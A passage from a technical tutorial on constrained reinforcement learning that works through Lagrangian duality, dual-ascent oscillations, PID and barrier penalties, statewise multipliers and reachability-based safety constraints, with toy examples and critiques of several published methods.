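The dual problem is to find the weight $\lambda^*$ that minimises this bound. For the delivery car with a budget of 3, the bound is 10 at a weight of 0, reaches its minimum of 8 at $\lambda^* = 1$, and is 10 at a weight of 2. Tossing a coin between routes A and C also earns 8, so the constrained problem and its dual have the same value.

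Altman's theory of CMDPs proves that this agreement, strong duality, holds whenever states and actions are finite and some policy meets the budget. The theorem assumes a fixed distribution of starting states and allows every randomised policy. Without randomised policies, a duality gap can appear, as it does for the delivery car, where route B earns only 7. A neural network of fixed size can represent only some of the randomised policies, so the theorem does not strictly cover such a network either.

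In *Confident Natural Policy Gradient for Local Planning in $q_{\pi}$-realizable Constrained MDPs*, Tian, Yang and Szepesvári (2024) use the same duality for problems that may have infinitely many states. They pose the problem as a search for a saddle point, a pair $(\pi^*,\lambda^*)$ in which the policy maximises the Lagrangian and the weight minimises it.

### How high the price can be

A search for $\lambda^*$ needs a range to search in, and strong duality supplies one. Suppose some policy $\bar\pi$ beats the budget by a margin $\zeta>0$, so that $J_c(\bar\pi)\le d-\zeta$. Let $J^*$ be the best reward within the budget. At $\lambda^*$ no policy scores above $J^*$, and that includes $\bar\pi$:

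$$J^*\ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi)-\lambda^*\big(J_c(\bar\pi)-d\big)\ \ge\ J_r(\bar\pi)+\lambda^*\zeta$$

Rearranging gives

$$\lambda^*\ \le\ \frac{J^*-J_r(\bar\pi)}{\zeta}$$

If rewards lie between 0 and 1, then $J^*$ is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ and $J_r(\bar\pi)$ is at least 0, so

$$\lambda^*\ \le\ \frac{1}{\zeta(1-\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\zeta=0.5$, the dual-optimal weight is at most 20.

Knowing a good safe policy makes the bound much tighter. For the delivery car, staying parked earns nothing and stays under the budget by 3, which gives $\lambda^*\le 8/3$. Route C earns 6 and stays under the budget by 2, which gives $\lambda^*\le 1$, a bound equal to the true value of $\lambda^*$.

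When costs cannot be negative, the margin $\zeta$ cannot exceed the budget $d$, so the bound loosens as the budget shrinks. At a budget of zero there is no margin and no bound of this kind. A small margin also slows learning. Tian and colleagues cite Vaswani and colleagues (2022), who showed that in finite problems the number of samples needed to guarantee no violation grows as $1/\zeta^2$, so halving the margin quadruples the data needed. Vaswani and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound, which means no algorithm can avoid this growth.

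### Moving the price towards the budget

The slope of $g$ at a given weight is $d-J_c(\pi_\lambda)$, where $\pi_\lambda$ is the best policy at that weight. If this policy costs more than the budget, $g$ slopes downwards and the weight should rise. If it costs less, the weight should fall. With a step size $\eta$, the rule is

$$\lambda\ \leftarrow\ \max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi_\lambda)-d)\}$$

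Papers call this dual ascent or dual descent, depending on their sign conventions.

The delivery car starts with a weight of 0.1 and a step size of 0.1. Route A is best and exceeds the budget by 2, so the weight rises by 0.2 per round until it reaches 1.1. At that weight route C is best and is 2 under budget, so the weight falls back to 0.9. The weight then alternates between 0.9 and 1.1 indefinitely, and the car between A and C. The weight stays within 0.1 of the correct value, but in every round the car uses a route that either breaks the budget or leaves 2 units of reward unearned.

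A smaller step size does not help, because the two routes have the same penalised value at the correct weight, as the two actions did in the crossing example. Massiani and colleagues give a simpler case. An agent in a safe state can stay there for no reward, or take a reward of 1 and fail on the next step. The discount factor is 0.1 and the risk budget, the permitted discounted probability of failure, is 0.01. If the agent chooses once and takes the risky action with probability $\theta$, its reward is $\theta$ and its risk is $0.1\,\theta$. The constrained optimum is therefore $\theta=0.1$.

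With a weight of $\lambda$ on the failure, the penalised score is

$$\theta\,(1-0.1\,\lambda)$$

At a weight of 9 the agent always takes the risk, which is ten times the budget. At 11 it never does, and earns nothing. At the dual-optimal weight of 10 both actions score zero, so every probability from 0 to 1 is equally good. (The published objective has an extra factor of $\gamma$, which changes neither the weight nor the probability.)

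Raising the risk budget from 0.01 to 0.05 makes $\theta=0.5$ optimal, but the dual-optimal weight is still 10. An agent that receives only the weight cannot tell which of the two budgets it must meet. Under strong duality, at least one of the policies that maximise the score at $\lambda^*$ solves the constrained problem, and here exactly one does. Massiani and colleagues point out that learning algorithms of this type typically assume that the policy they find is feasible, but a policy that maximises the score at $\lambda^*$ may not be.

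If the budget is zero, the difficulty disappears, because any weight above 10 makes the agent avoid the risk entirely. The problem is then an ordinary MDP restricted to the feasible set.

### Recovering the right mixture

One repair is to keep every policy from the search and pick one at random at the start of each episode. In the first 100 rounds of the delivery example, the car uses route A 52 times and route C 48 times. Picking one of these 100 policies at random gives an expected cost of 3.08 and an expected reward of 8.08, close to the correct 3 and 8.

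The excess shrinks for a general reason. Each update raises the weight by at least $\eta$ times that round's excess, so after $K$ rounds

$$\text{average excess}\ \le\ \frac{\lambda_K-\lambda_0}{\eta K}$$

In the example this is $0.8/10=0.08$. As long as the weight stays bounded, the average excess tends to zero. If every round uses the best policy for its weight, the average reward also ends up within about $\eta e^2/2$ of the optimum, where $e$ is the largest excess or shortfall in any round. For the car that is 0.2.

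Tian and colleagues prove guarantees of this type when the algorithm must estimate the values. In the relaxed version, the averaged policy is within $\epsilon$ of the best reward and breaks the constraint by at most $\epsilon$. In the strict version, it does not break the constraint. Both guarantees hold with high probability, and the number of simulator queries grows as $1/\epsilon^3$, so halving $\epsilon$ takes eight times as many queries. They assume that the value of every policy is approximately linear in known features, and that the simulator can restart from any state it has visited.

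The guarantee holds when the agent draws one policy at the start of an episode and keeps it until the end. Averaging the policies' action probabilities in each state, or their network weights, gives a different policy without that guarantee. The designer also has to store many policies, and some exceed the budget by a wide margin. A passenger in the delivery car, for example, has an even chance of a trip with a constraint cost of 5.

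Linear programming avoids the search altogether. Let $x(s,a)$ be the expected discounted number of times that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and let $\mu(s)$ be the probability of starting in $s$. The program is

$$\max_{x\ge 0}\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,r(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_{s,a}x(s,a)\,c(s,a)\le d$$

$$\sum_a x(s,a)=\mu(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,x(s',a')\quad\text{for every } s$$

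The last line requires that the agent be in a state only if it started there or reached it by a transition. The policy's probability of taking $a$ in $s$ is then the share of visits to $s$ in which the agent takes $a$. De Cooman and Suykens build their framework on programs of this type.

The program also solves a version of Massiani and colleagues' example in which the agent faces the same choice again after every step in the safe state. Let $x$ be the discounted number of times it stays and $y$ the number of times it takes the risk. The flow condition is $x+y=1+0.1x$ and the budget is $0.1y\le 0.01$, so $y=0.1$ and $x=1$. The optimal probability of taking the risk is therefore $0.1/1.1$, or one in eleven. This method gives the exact policy, including its randomness, but it needs the transition probabilities and a table with an entry for every state and action, neither of which is available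 to a robot with a camera.

The third repair is to add an entropy bonus of strength $\alpha$, so that a tie no longer leaves the policy undetermined. De Cooman and Suykens show that each action's probability then grows exponentially with its score divided by $\alpha$. In the single-choice example with $\alpha=0.1$, a weight of 12.2 makes the agent take the risk with probability 0.1. This probability varies continuously with the weight, so adjusting the weight can now meet the budget exactly.

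This guarantees only the solution of the altered problem. With $|\mathcal A|$ actions, its reward can fall short of the original optimum by up to $\alpha\log|\mathcal A|/(1-\gamma)$, because the agent sometimes picks worse actions. Lowering $\alpha$ reduces this loss but makes the policy change more abruptly with the weight.

### Learning the policy and the price together

The delivery car could switch to the best route for each new weight at once. A robot that learns with a neural network improves a little at a time, so its policy is never quite the best one for the current weight. A typical training round goes as follows:

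1. Run the current policy for a batch of episodes and measure the average cost.
2. Update the estimates of the reward value and the cost value.
3. Shift the policy towards actions with a higher $Q_r-\lambda Q_c$.
4. Raise $\lambda$ if the measured cost is above the budget and lower it if the cost is below.

Steps 3 and 4 interfere with each other. The slope of $g$ depends on the cost of the best policy at the current weight, but step 4 uses the cost of the agent's current policy. If the weight changes slowly, the policy has time to become almost optimal for each weight, so the measured cost is close to the best policy's cost. The convergence proof for *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (RCPO), a 2018 method by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, relies on the weight changing more slowly than the policy. Stooke and colleagues observe that changing the weight slowly also means the agent goes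 through many unsafe policies before the penalty takes full effect.

RCPO uses construction A, while Stooke and colleagues use construction B, which copes better with a fast-changing weight.

### Why the cost overshoots

In many training runs, cost and weight rise and fall in waves. Stooke and colleagues (2020) explained this with control theory. The update adds up past violations, which engineers call integral control. The weight keeps rising while cost is above the limit and starts to fall only once cost is below it. The weight therefore peaks just as cost returns to the limit, and at that point it is too high and pushes cost far below the limit.

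An original toy model shows the size of the effect. Suppose the correct weight is 2, the cost limit is 25, and cost changes in each iteration by 2 minus the current weight. If $e$ is the excess over the limit and $K_I$ is the step size of the weight, then in continuous time

$$\dot e=2-\lambda,\qquad \dot\lambda=K_I\,e,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \ddot e=-K_I\,e$$

This is the equation of a spring without friction. With $K_I=0.01$, a starting weight of zero and a starting cost below the limit, cost rises by 2 per iteration, crosses the limit and peaks at 45. By the time cost returns to the limit of 25, the weight has reached 4, twice its correct value, so cost keeps falling to 5. The cycle takes 63 iterations and never dies out. Real problems usually have some friction, which Platt and Barr showed in 1988 comes from the curvature of the objective and the constraint. This toy model has no curvature.

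Stooke and colleagues add friction through the update rule. Their PID method (for proportional, integral and derivative) sets

$$\lambda=\max\{0,\ K_P\,e+K_I\,I+K_D\,\partial\}$$

where $I$ is the running sum of past excesses, kept at zero or above, and $\partial$ is the latest rise in cost, or zero if cost fell. The proportional term responds to the present excess, so it shrinks as soon as cost comes down. In the toy model it turns the equation into $\ddot e+K_P\,\dot e+K_I\,e=0$. With $K_P=0.2$, cost peaks at 32 and settles at the limit without dropping below it.

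The derivative term raises the weight while cost is still climbing towards the limit. With $K_D=3$ and no proportional term, cost approaches the limit at 0.5 per iteration and peaks at 35, but continues to oscillate. The integral term is still needed because a purely proportional rule with $K_P=0.2$ could sustain a weight of 2 only if cost stayed 10 above the limit.

The experiments used simulated robots, from a simple point to a four-legged machine with 12 joints, that had to reach targets among hazards. With the traditional update, cost oscillated or overshot in most of the tasks. A larger integral step reduced the oscillations, but returns fell because the weight swung between extremes. In one task with the four-legged robot and a cost limit of 50, adding a proportional term removed most of the oscillations over a wide range of integral steps and kept returns relatively high. In another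 task, the derivative term removed the overshoot.

Later results are less favourable. *CSPO* reports that a PID method earned a reward of 2,798 with a running half-cheetah robot, against 1,841 for a plain Lagrangian method, and both kept the constraint cost under the limit of 25. But when a point robot had to reach a goal, the PID method earned only 6.4, against 21.8 for the plain method. A plausible reason is that the same control gains cannot suit both rewards in the thousands and rewards in the tens. Damping the weight removes the waves, but the designer must then tune three gains instead of one step size.

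### A penalty that starts before the limit

Another approach replaces the learned weight with a formula that reacts at once. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*, use a barrier, a penalty that grows as the expected cost approaches the limit from below. If $e$ is the signed violation and $\tau$ a constant, the barrier acts like a weight of

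$$\lambda(e)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{1}{\tau\,|e|} & \text{if } e\le -1/\tau^2\\[6pt] \tau & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

With $\tau=20$, the weight is 0.05 when the policy is one unit under budget and 0.5 when it is a tenth of a unit under. The weight is 20 when the policy is just under budget, at budget or over budget.

Yang and colleagues contrast this with a Lagrangian penalty that is zero until the constraint is violated, but that describes a rectified penalty. A signed Lagrangian with a positive weight penalises every unit of cost, both below and above the limit. Its weakness is instead that the weight increases too late.

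The barrier removes this delay and breaks the tie. For the delivery car with $\tau=20$, the barrier's weight equals the correct weight of 1 when the constraint cost is 0.05 under budget. The unique optimal mixture of A and C therefore has a constraint cost of 2.95 and a reward of 7.95. The loss of 0.05 agrees with their theorem, which bounds the gap by $1/\tau$ per constraint plus a term for an exploration bonus that the method adds near the limit.

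The designer still has to choose $\tau$ and can set it too low, as with a fixed penalty. The barrier's weight never exceeds $\tau$, so if $\lambda^*$ is higher than $\tau$, the best policy breaks the constraint. When the designer knows a policy that satisfies the constraint with some margin, the bound on $\lambda^*$ derived above gives a safe choice of $\tau$.

They tested the method on four running robots, with six training runs each, and set each cost limit at half the cost of an unconstrained agent. The table shows the average return and cost for their method and a Lagrangian method.

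| Robot (cost limit) | Barrier: return, cost | Lagrangian: return, cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (250) | 1,342, 240 | 1,307, 260 |
| Walker (333) | 3,573, 313 | 2,786, 296 |
| Ant (465) | 3,752, 448 | 3,444, 467 |
| Half-cheetah (450) | 3,747, 432 | 3,303, 515 |

The barrier method met every limit and had the highest return on every robot. Its cost was also far steadier. On the half-cheetah, the 95% interval was ±16 around the average, compared with ±294 for the Lagrangian method. The comparison did not include a PID method, so the results do not show whether a barrier works better than a well-damped weight.

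One of their theoretical claims is too strong. The claim is that, from any initial policy, the barrier method's advantage over Lagrangian methods in total violations grows without limit. If a Lagrangian method stops violating the constraint after some point, its total stays finite, and the barrier method's advantage can't exceed that total because its own total can't be negative.

### Correcting according to how the constraint responds

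*CSPO* keeps the learned weight and adds a temporary one while the policy is over budget. Its starting point is that the same violation may need a large or a small change to the policy, depending on how strongly cost responds to the network's parameters. If $\nabla e$ is the gradient of the excess $e$ with respect to those parameters, the shortest step back to the limit has length $e/\|\nabla e\|$. The method therefore uses a total weight of

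$$\lambda+\alpha\,\frac{\max\{0,e\}}{\|\nabla e\|^2}$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, sets the fraction of the violation to correct. For an excess of 2 and $\alpha=0.5$, the extra weight is 1 where the gradient has length 1 and about 0.06 where it has length 4. A strong correction in the second case would overshoot.

The extra weight vanishes when the policy meets the budget, so it does not change the solution. The paper proves that the original and modified problems have the same points satisfying the first-order conditions for a constrained optimum. A quadratic penalty alone would leave the policy slightly over budget, but here the learned $\lambda$ still penalises the constraint cost once the violation is gone.

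The evaluation compared CSPO with eleven other methods on nine robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and five training runs per method. CSPO had the best return within the limit on all four navigation tasks. On the half-cheetah task, its return was 2,008, compared with 2,871 for FOCOPS, a first-order method that also stayed within the limit.

The gain from the gradient scaling itself seems modest. In the point robot's goal task, CSPO earned 23.8 and APPO, which adds a quadratic penalty without the scaling, earned 23.1, with overlapping 95% intervals. The intervals also overlap in two of the other navigation tasks. The scaling does change how the agent recovers. A simulated humanoid took an average of 2.3 training epochs to return to safety where cost responded weakly and 6.2 where it responded strongly, and it lost almost no reward in either case.

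CSPO shortens the violations that occur while the weight $\lambda$ slowly adjusts. Its guarantee that cost falls applies only to violations above a threshold proportional to $1/\alpha$, so correcting smaller ones still depends on the slow adjustment of $\lambda$. According to the paper, noisy estimates of the cost gradient weaken the method, and the best $\alpha$ depends on the task. The experiments used 0.85 for the running robots and 0.3 for navigation.

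### Computing the weight from recorded episodes

The step size of the weight is itself a source of trouble, and the obvious way to eliminate it fails. Hold the policy fixed at an expected cost $c$ and look for the weight between 0 and some cap that minimises $\lambda(d-c)$. The answer is zero whenever the policy is under budget and the cap whenever it is over. Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replace this switch with a smooth response. Their weight solves

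$$\lambda=\beta\,\big(c+m(\lambda)-d\big)$$

within the range from zero to the cap. Here $\beta$ is a constant and $m(\lambda)$ is a second average of the recorded episodes' costs that gives more influence to episodes with a high reward after the penalty. The equation has exactly one solution, and a short numerical search finds it without a step size.

If every episode has the same cost, then $m=c$ and the weight is $\beta(2c-d)$. The penalty starts once the cost exceeds half the limit $d$, so this method can also penalise the policy before it violates the constraint. When $c=d$, the weight is $\beta d$, which is the correct weight only if $\beta=\lambda^*/d$.

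The delivery car example shows how much the final cost depends on $\beta$. At a weight of 1, routes A and C have the same penalised reward, so $m$ equals $c$ for any mixture of them. With a negligible entropy bonus to make the policy respond smoothly, the car settles where $1=\beta(2c-3)$. If $\beta=1/3$, the cost is 3, as it should be. If $\beta=1$, the cost is 2 and the car loses one unit of reward. If $\beta=0.2$, the cost is 4 and the car exceeds its budget. Yu and colleagues prove exact optimality only for a $\beta$ matched to $\lambda^*$, which the procedure is meant to find.

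For other values, they prove a bound on the violation that tightens as $\beta$ grows and a bound on the lost reward that loosens. A larger $\beta$ can also make training unstable, since their convergence proof requires $\beta$ to be small relative to the strength of the entropy bonus. The proof covers finite tables of states and actions.

The experiments use neural networks, which the proof does not cover. On HASARD, a set of tasks in which the agent sees through a first-person camera, a version of the method exceeded the average reward of human players in six of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within the budget. In four of those six, its cost was also lower than the humans'.

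## A separate weight for every state

Even a well-tuned single weight limits only the average cost over starting states. The agent then incurs cost wherever it gains the most reward per unit of cost, even in the most dangerous states.

Suppose a car starts in a town or in the country with equal probability, and the cost budget is 1. Driving slowly has zero reward and zero cost in either place.

| Start | Driving fast: reward, cost | With a single weight of 1.4 | With a budget for each start |
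|---|---|---|---|
| Town | 3, 2 | always fast, cost 2 | fast half the time, cost 1 |
| Country | 1, 0.8 | always slow, cost 0 | always fast, cost 0.8 |

With the single weight, driving fast scores $3-2.8=0.2$ in the town and $1-1.12=-0.12$ in the country, so the car drives fast only in the town. This policy is optimal for a budget on the average cost, which is 1. However, the cost in the town is twice the budget, and the average stays within the budget only because the car drives slowly in the country, where driving fast would also be within the budget.

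Ma and colleagues make this objection in *Feasible Actor-Critic*, and add that an average doesn't show which states are safe. In one of their robot tasks, they plotted the cost values of a batch of states while a single-weight method was training. The values were spread roughly symmetrically around the limit, so the average was acceptable even though about half the states exceeded the limit.

### One constraint and one weight per state

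Feasible Actor-Critic applies the budget to each feasible starting state separately, so that $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$ in all of them. Each constraint has its own multiplier $\lambda(s)$, and the textbook Lagrangian would subtract the sum of $\lambda(s)(V_c^\pi(s)-d)$ over all feasible starting states. Nobody can compute that sum for a robot, because it has infinitely many states and the designer does not know which are feasible. Ma and colleagues therefore use an average over the starting distribution $\mu$, which an algorithm can estimate from samples:

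$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mu}\big[V_r^\pi(s)-\lambda(s)\,(V_c^\pi(s)-d)\big]$$

By their equivalence theorem, if this statewise Lagrangian has an optimal policy and optimal weights, that policy solves the constrained problem. The proof multiplies each constraint by $\mu(s)$, which is positive wherever episodes can start. In those states, $\mu(s)(V_c^\pi(s)-d)\le 0$ is equivalent to $V_c^\pi(s)\le d$, so the multiplication only rescales the weights. In the example, the town's weight is 0.75 in the sum and 1.5 in the average.

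The theorem assumes that the optimal weights exist, and Ma and colleagues assume strong duality for simplicity. The theorem also does not remove the ties that occur with a single weight. At a weight of 1.5, driving fast and driving slowly in the town both score zero, so the weight does not make the car drive fast exactly half the time.

Protecting every state lowers the average reward in the example from 1.5 to 1.25. Ma and colleagues nevertheless state a theorem that the statewise optimum earns at least as much as the optimum under an average budget. Another of their theorems shows that, when all starting states are feasible, the statewise optimum can at most equal the other. Any policy that meets the budget from every start also meets it on average, so the statewise problem chooses from a smaller set of policies and cannot have a better optimum. The proof of the first theorem relies on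 a mistaken lemma that minimising a jointly convex function over one of its variables leaves a concave function, when it leaves a convex one.

### How to read the weights

Training raises $\lambda(s)$ in states over budget and lowers it in states under budget, so the output of the multiplier network, which supplies these weights, falls into one of three cases.

- **Zero:** the constraint is slack. Driving fast in the country costs 0.8, so the weight there falls to zero.
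- **Positive and finite:** the constraint binds. In the town, the car would drive fast more often if the budget allowed it.
- **Growing without limit:** no policy can meet the budget. If a third road were so icy that even the slowest driving cost 1.3, every update would raise its weight.

A weight cannot reach infinity in a running program, so Ma and colleagues treat any weight above a threshold as infinite. They set the threshold at 2 in their navigation tasks, based on the ratio of the average gradient sizes of the reward and cost values. In one recorded episode, the weight rose above 2 when a moving block came close to the robot, and the robot turned and waited. Once the block had moved away, the weight fell below 2 and the robot went round some fixed obstacles. Near the goal, the weight fell to zero and the robot drove straight ahead.

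The weight separates infeasible states from feasible ones better than the cost value alone. A cost value above the budget may mean that the state is infeasible, or only that the current policy is poor. The weight accumulates past violations, so it stays moderate where training soon fixes the problem. It is still a rough guide, because a feasible state that the agent has handled badly for a long time also gets a large weight.

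The cap $\lambda_{\max}$ on these weights must be high enough for safety to outweigh reward in infeasible states. Suppose a crash is inevitable, and accelerating earns 10 more reward than braking but increases the violation by 0.2. The agent brakes only if the cap is above $10/0.2=50$.

This interpretation also fails when costs cannot be negative and the budget is zero. The cost value then never falls below the budget, so no update lowers a weight. Errors early in training therefore leave safe states with permanently high weights.

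### What Feasible Actor-Critic achieved

Ma and colleagues tested the method on two simulated navigation tasks in which a robot collects bonuses among obstacles. They required that at most 10% of its actions be unsafe, and converted this limit to a budget of 10 on the discounted cost from each state by dividing 0.1 by $1-\gamma=0.01$. Even this statewise budget allows ten unsafe actions in a row from any state, because their total discounted cost is about 9.6.

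They compared it with single-weight versions of TRPO and PPO, two standard policy-gradient algorithms, and with Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO), which restricts each policy update instead of learning a weight. The returns and rates are averages over five training runs. An episode counted as dangerous if more than 10% of its actions were unsafe.

| Task | Method | Return | Unsafe actions | Dangerous episodes in 100 |
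|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot, buttons | Statewise weights | 17.1 | 6.4% | 3 |
| | TRPO, single weight | 18.8 | 10.5% | 52 |
| | PPO, single weight | 20.5 | 11.1% | 66 |
| | CPO | 25.7 | 13.2% | 73 |
| Car robot, goal | Statewise weights | 7.5 | 6.1% | 8 |
| | TRPO, single weight | 12.5 | 12.3% | 69 |
| | PPO, single weight | 11.0 | 9.8% | 47 |
| | CPO | 18.6 | 16.7% | 77 |

Separate weights may not be the cause of the large drop in dangerous episodes. The statewise method had far fewer unsafe actions on average than the limit allowed, and a single-weight method with a limit of 6% might also have had few episodes above 10%. The learning algorithms also differ, since Feasible Actor-Critic reuses stored experience and the other methods do not. A fair test would match the average cost and the learning algorithm, and then compare how the cost varies between states.

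On each of three walking robots with a speed limit of 1.5, the statewise method had the highest average return and kept the average speed within the limit. Its lead was negligible on the half-cheetah, where its average return was 1,318 and CPO's was 1,303, with a standard deviation of 120 between CPO's runs. On the two-legged walker, its average return was 1,651, compared with 1,483 for single-weight TRPO, whose average speed of 1.67 exceeded the limit.

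### Penalising the worst violation

Total cost is an odd measure of safety for a car that must always keep its distance, because a collision happens at a single moment. In *Reachability Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues constrain the worst violation ahead, $V_h^\pi(s)$. Starting from state $s$, the policy $\pi$ never violates the constraint exactly when this safety value is zero or less. The policy maximises $Q_r(s,a)-\lambda(s)\,Q_h(s,a)$, where $Q_h$ is the action version of the safety value and a network again supplies $\lambda(s)$. Because the violation $h(s)$ can be negative, training lowers the weight in states with room to spare, which avoids the problem with a zero budget on non-negative costs.

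The goal is to maximise reward among policies that stay safe forever if the starting state is feasible, and to minimise the worst violation, whatever the reward, if it is not. If the starting states include the whole feasible set, any policy that meets the constraints is safe from every state where safety is possible. Earlier work on reachability and learning produced only the safest policy, which always keeps as far from danger as it can. Here the agent needs the safest action only at the edge of the feasible set.

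The formulation can also handle a hard budget on a running total. The designer adds the remaining budget to the state and sets $h$ to its negative, so a violation begins when the remaining budget drops below zero.

Yu and colleagues prove that their algorithm converges to a locally optimal policy. The proof uses three time scales. The estimates of $Q_r$ and $Q_h$ change fastest, the policy changes more slowly, and the weights change slowest of all. As in the proof for a single weight, the slower quantities respond to faster ones that have in effect already settled. The algorithm converges to a local saddle point of the Lagrangian.

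The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics and four further conditions:

- There are finitely many states and actions, episodes have a bounded length, and rewards and violations are bounded.
- Some policy is safe from every feasible starting state.
- The networks for the values, policy and weights vary smoothly with their parameters.
- The three step sizes shrink at suitable rates, with each slower one becoming negligible next to the faster one.

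The first condition requires a finite number of actions, but the algorithm uses the gradient of the values with respect to the action, which requires a continuous range. The second is called "strict feasibility" but does not require any margin. At the edge of the feasible set, even the best policy only just avoids a violation, so Slater's condition fails there and the optimal weight may not be finite. Yu and colleagues acknowledge other gaps, including that their experiments use continuous states and learning rates that satisfy only the required ordering.

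### From a moving point to a flying robot

The first experiment used a double integrator, an object that moves along a line with an acceleration the agent controls. Its position and velocity must stay between −5 and 5, and its acceleration between −0.5 and 0.5. An object moving towards the boundary at speed $v$ needs a distance of $v^2$ to stop, so at a speed of 2 towards the upper limit it must be at position 1 or below. Yu and colleagues computed the exact feasible set numerically, and the learned set matched it closely. A controller based on a control barrier function, which limits how fast the system may approach danger, gave a smaller set.

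In the second experiment, a simulated quadrotor had to follow a circle of radius 1 centred at a height of 1, while staying between heights of 0.5 and 1.5. The top and bottom of the circle were therefore out of bounds. Over five runs, the reachability method learned to follow the circle accurately within the limits and never violated them. A barrier-function method also avoided violations, but it flew horizontally instead of following the circle. A method using a hand-designed safety index flew above the upper limit. A single-weight method and a fixed penalty had higher returns but frequently violated the limits. The fixed penalty had a coefficient of only 0.5, so this result does not show that a large enough penalty would fail.

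The third experiment used Safety Gym, a set of simulated navigation tasks, with a point, a car and a four-legged robot that sensed obstacles through simulated lidar. The reachability method had the lowest violation rates, and its returns were similar to or better than those of the other constrained methods. It had more violations early in training because it explores the edge of the feasible set instead of staying well inside it. Its safety claims therefore apply to the trained policy and not to training.

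### Weights in the wrong place

The method of Yu and colleagues has the same mismatch between the Lagrangian and the training loss as that of Ma and colleagues. The Lagrangian applies the weight of an episode's starting state to every choice in the episode, but the training loss, which averages over replayed states, applies the weight of the state where the agent makes each choice, as in construction B.

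The convergence proof of Yu and colleagues treats gradients from replayed states as samples of the gradient of the starting-state Lagrangian. This is correct only if the two state distributions and the weights agree, so the theorem does not cover the algorithm they ran, even with finite states and exact values.

An original example shows that the error can be permanent when the budget is positive. Let $\gamma=0.9$ and $d=1.5$. At $s_0$ the agent has only one action, which costs 1 and leads to $s_1$. At $s_1$ it can take a prize (reward 1, cost 1) or leave it (reward 0.2, cost 0). If it takes the prize with probability $p$, the expected cost from $s_0$ is $1+0.9p$, so $p$ must be at most 5/9.

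In the Lagrangian, a weight above 0.8 at $s_0$ makes the agent leave the prize. Under the training loss, the following happens instead:

1. From $s_1$, the cost is at most 1, which is below the budget, so $\lambda(s_1)$ falls to zero.
2. The agent therefore always takes the prize, and the cost from $s_0$ is 1.9.
3. This exceeds the budget, so $\lambda(s_0)$ rises, but it affects only the choice at $s_0$, where there is just one action.

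The violation never ends, so $\lambda(s_0)$ grows without limit. Anyone reading the weights would conclude that $s_0$ is infeasible, although leaving the prize incurs a cost of only 1. Starting some episodes at $s_1$ would not help, because the budget there would still be slack. A single weight tuned on the cost from $s_0$ would work better, since it also applies at $s_1$ and would stop falling before it reached zero.

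This failure cannot last under a zero-violation constraint. If the policy will incur a cost from a state, that state's constraint is violated, so the weight rises at $s_1$ as well as at $s_0$. Once the agent is safe from every feasible state, the weights at those states multiply a cost of zero. Conflicts can still occur during training, while some weights are too low. A lasting conflict is possible when the budget is positive. Ma and colleagues used a budget of 10 in their navigation tests but did not check for such a conflict.

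Their proof of the reward theorem also assumes that this conflict does not arise. It treats the best average score of a single policy as equal to the average of the best scores from each state, on the grounds that a network can represent any policy. Even with such a network, the two can differ. In the earlier prize example, with weights of 2 at $s_0$ and 0.5 at $s_1$, the best scores from the two states are 0.18 and 0.5, which average 0.34. They require different choices at $s_1$, so the best average a single policy can achieve is 0.25.

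Yu and colleagues use a similar step in their proof that a high cap gives the right policy, but only to separate feasible states from infeasible ones. That use is much safer because a policy that meets the constraints never leaves the feasible set, and an agent that starts outside that set has its worst violation before entering it.

Penalising the worst violation creates a different conflict, because the worst violation is a maximum rather than a sum. Suppose an agent has a violation of 2 now, and on the next step can take either a reward of 1 with another violation of 2, or no reward and no violation. From the first state, the worst violation is 2 either way, so the agent plans to take the reward. One step later, with a constant weight of 1, taking the reward scores $1-2=-1$ and the safe action scores 0, so the agent's preference reverses even though the weight and the discount factor are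 the same in every state.

### Constraining only the next step

A constraint on the agent's immediate action avoids both conflicts. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, present a method of this kind, Safe Set Actor-Critic. It keeps the multiplier network and replaces the total cost with a safety index, a function that rises as danger approaches. For collisions, the index is

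$$\phi(s)=\sigma+D_{\min}^{\,n}-D^n-k\dot D$$

where $D$ is the distance to the obstacle, $\dot D$ is its rate of change, $D_{\min}$ is the safe distance, and $\sigma$, $n$ and $k$ are constants. With $\sigma=0.1$, $n=2$, $k=1$ and a safe distance of 2 metres, a car 3 metres from an obstacle has an index of −0.9 when it approaches at 4 m/s and 1.1 when it approaches at 6 m/s. The constraint is that the next state $s'$ must satisfy

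$$\phi(s')\le\max\{\phi(s)-\eta,\,0\}$$

With $\eta=0.1$, the slower car may take any action that keeps its index at zero or below, and the faster car must reduce its index to 1.0 or less in the next step.

The method learns a cost value with a discount factor of zero, which measures how far each action breaks this rule. The weight at a state therefore applies only to the choice made there. If the weights enforce the rule at every state, the problem is an ordinary MDP with fewer permitted actions, and one policy is best from every state.

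The index also signals danger before any harm occurs. With a cost of 1 for each collision, an agent that has learned to avoid collisions stops seeing them and can gradually forget the danger. The researchers set the budget of several existing methods to zero and found that none converged to a policy without violations. They report that their own method converged to such a policy in every environment, including a test that connected a real autonomous-vehicle controller to a simulated road.

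The guarantee holds only if the designer chooses the index's constants so that some action satisfies the rule in every state in question. In Yu and colleagues' quadrotor experiment, an index with the same general form gave an inaccurate feasible set, and the policy trained with it broke the height limit.

### When the dynamics are random

Yu and colleagues assume that an action in a given state always has the same result. If results are random, most states have some chance of an eventual violation, and a rule that allows none would leave the feasible set small or empty. The recursion for the worst violation also fails. Suppose the present violation is 1 and the next will be 0 or 2 with equal probability, after which the episode ends. The expected worst violation is $(1+2)/2=1.5$, but the recursion gives 1, the larger of the present violation and the expected next one.

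Ganai, Gong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Reachability Estimation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, respond by learning the probability of ever entering an unsafe state. This probability, $\varphi^\pi(s)$, has a valid recursion:

$$\varphi^\pi(s)=\max\big\{\mathbf 1[s\text{ is unsafe}],\ \mathbb{E}\,\varphi^\pi(s')\big\}$$

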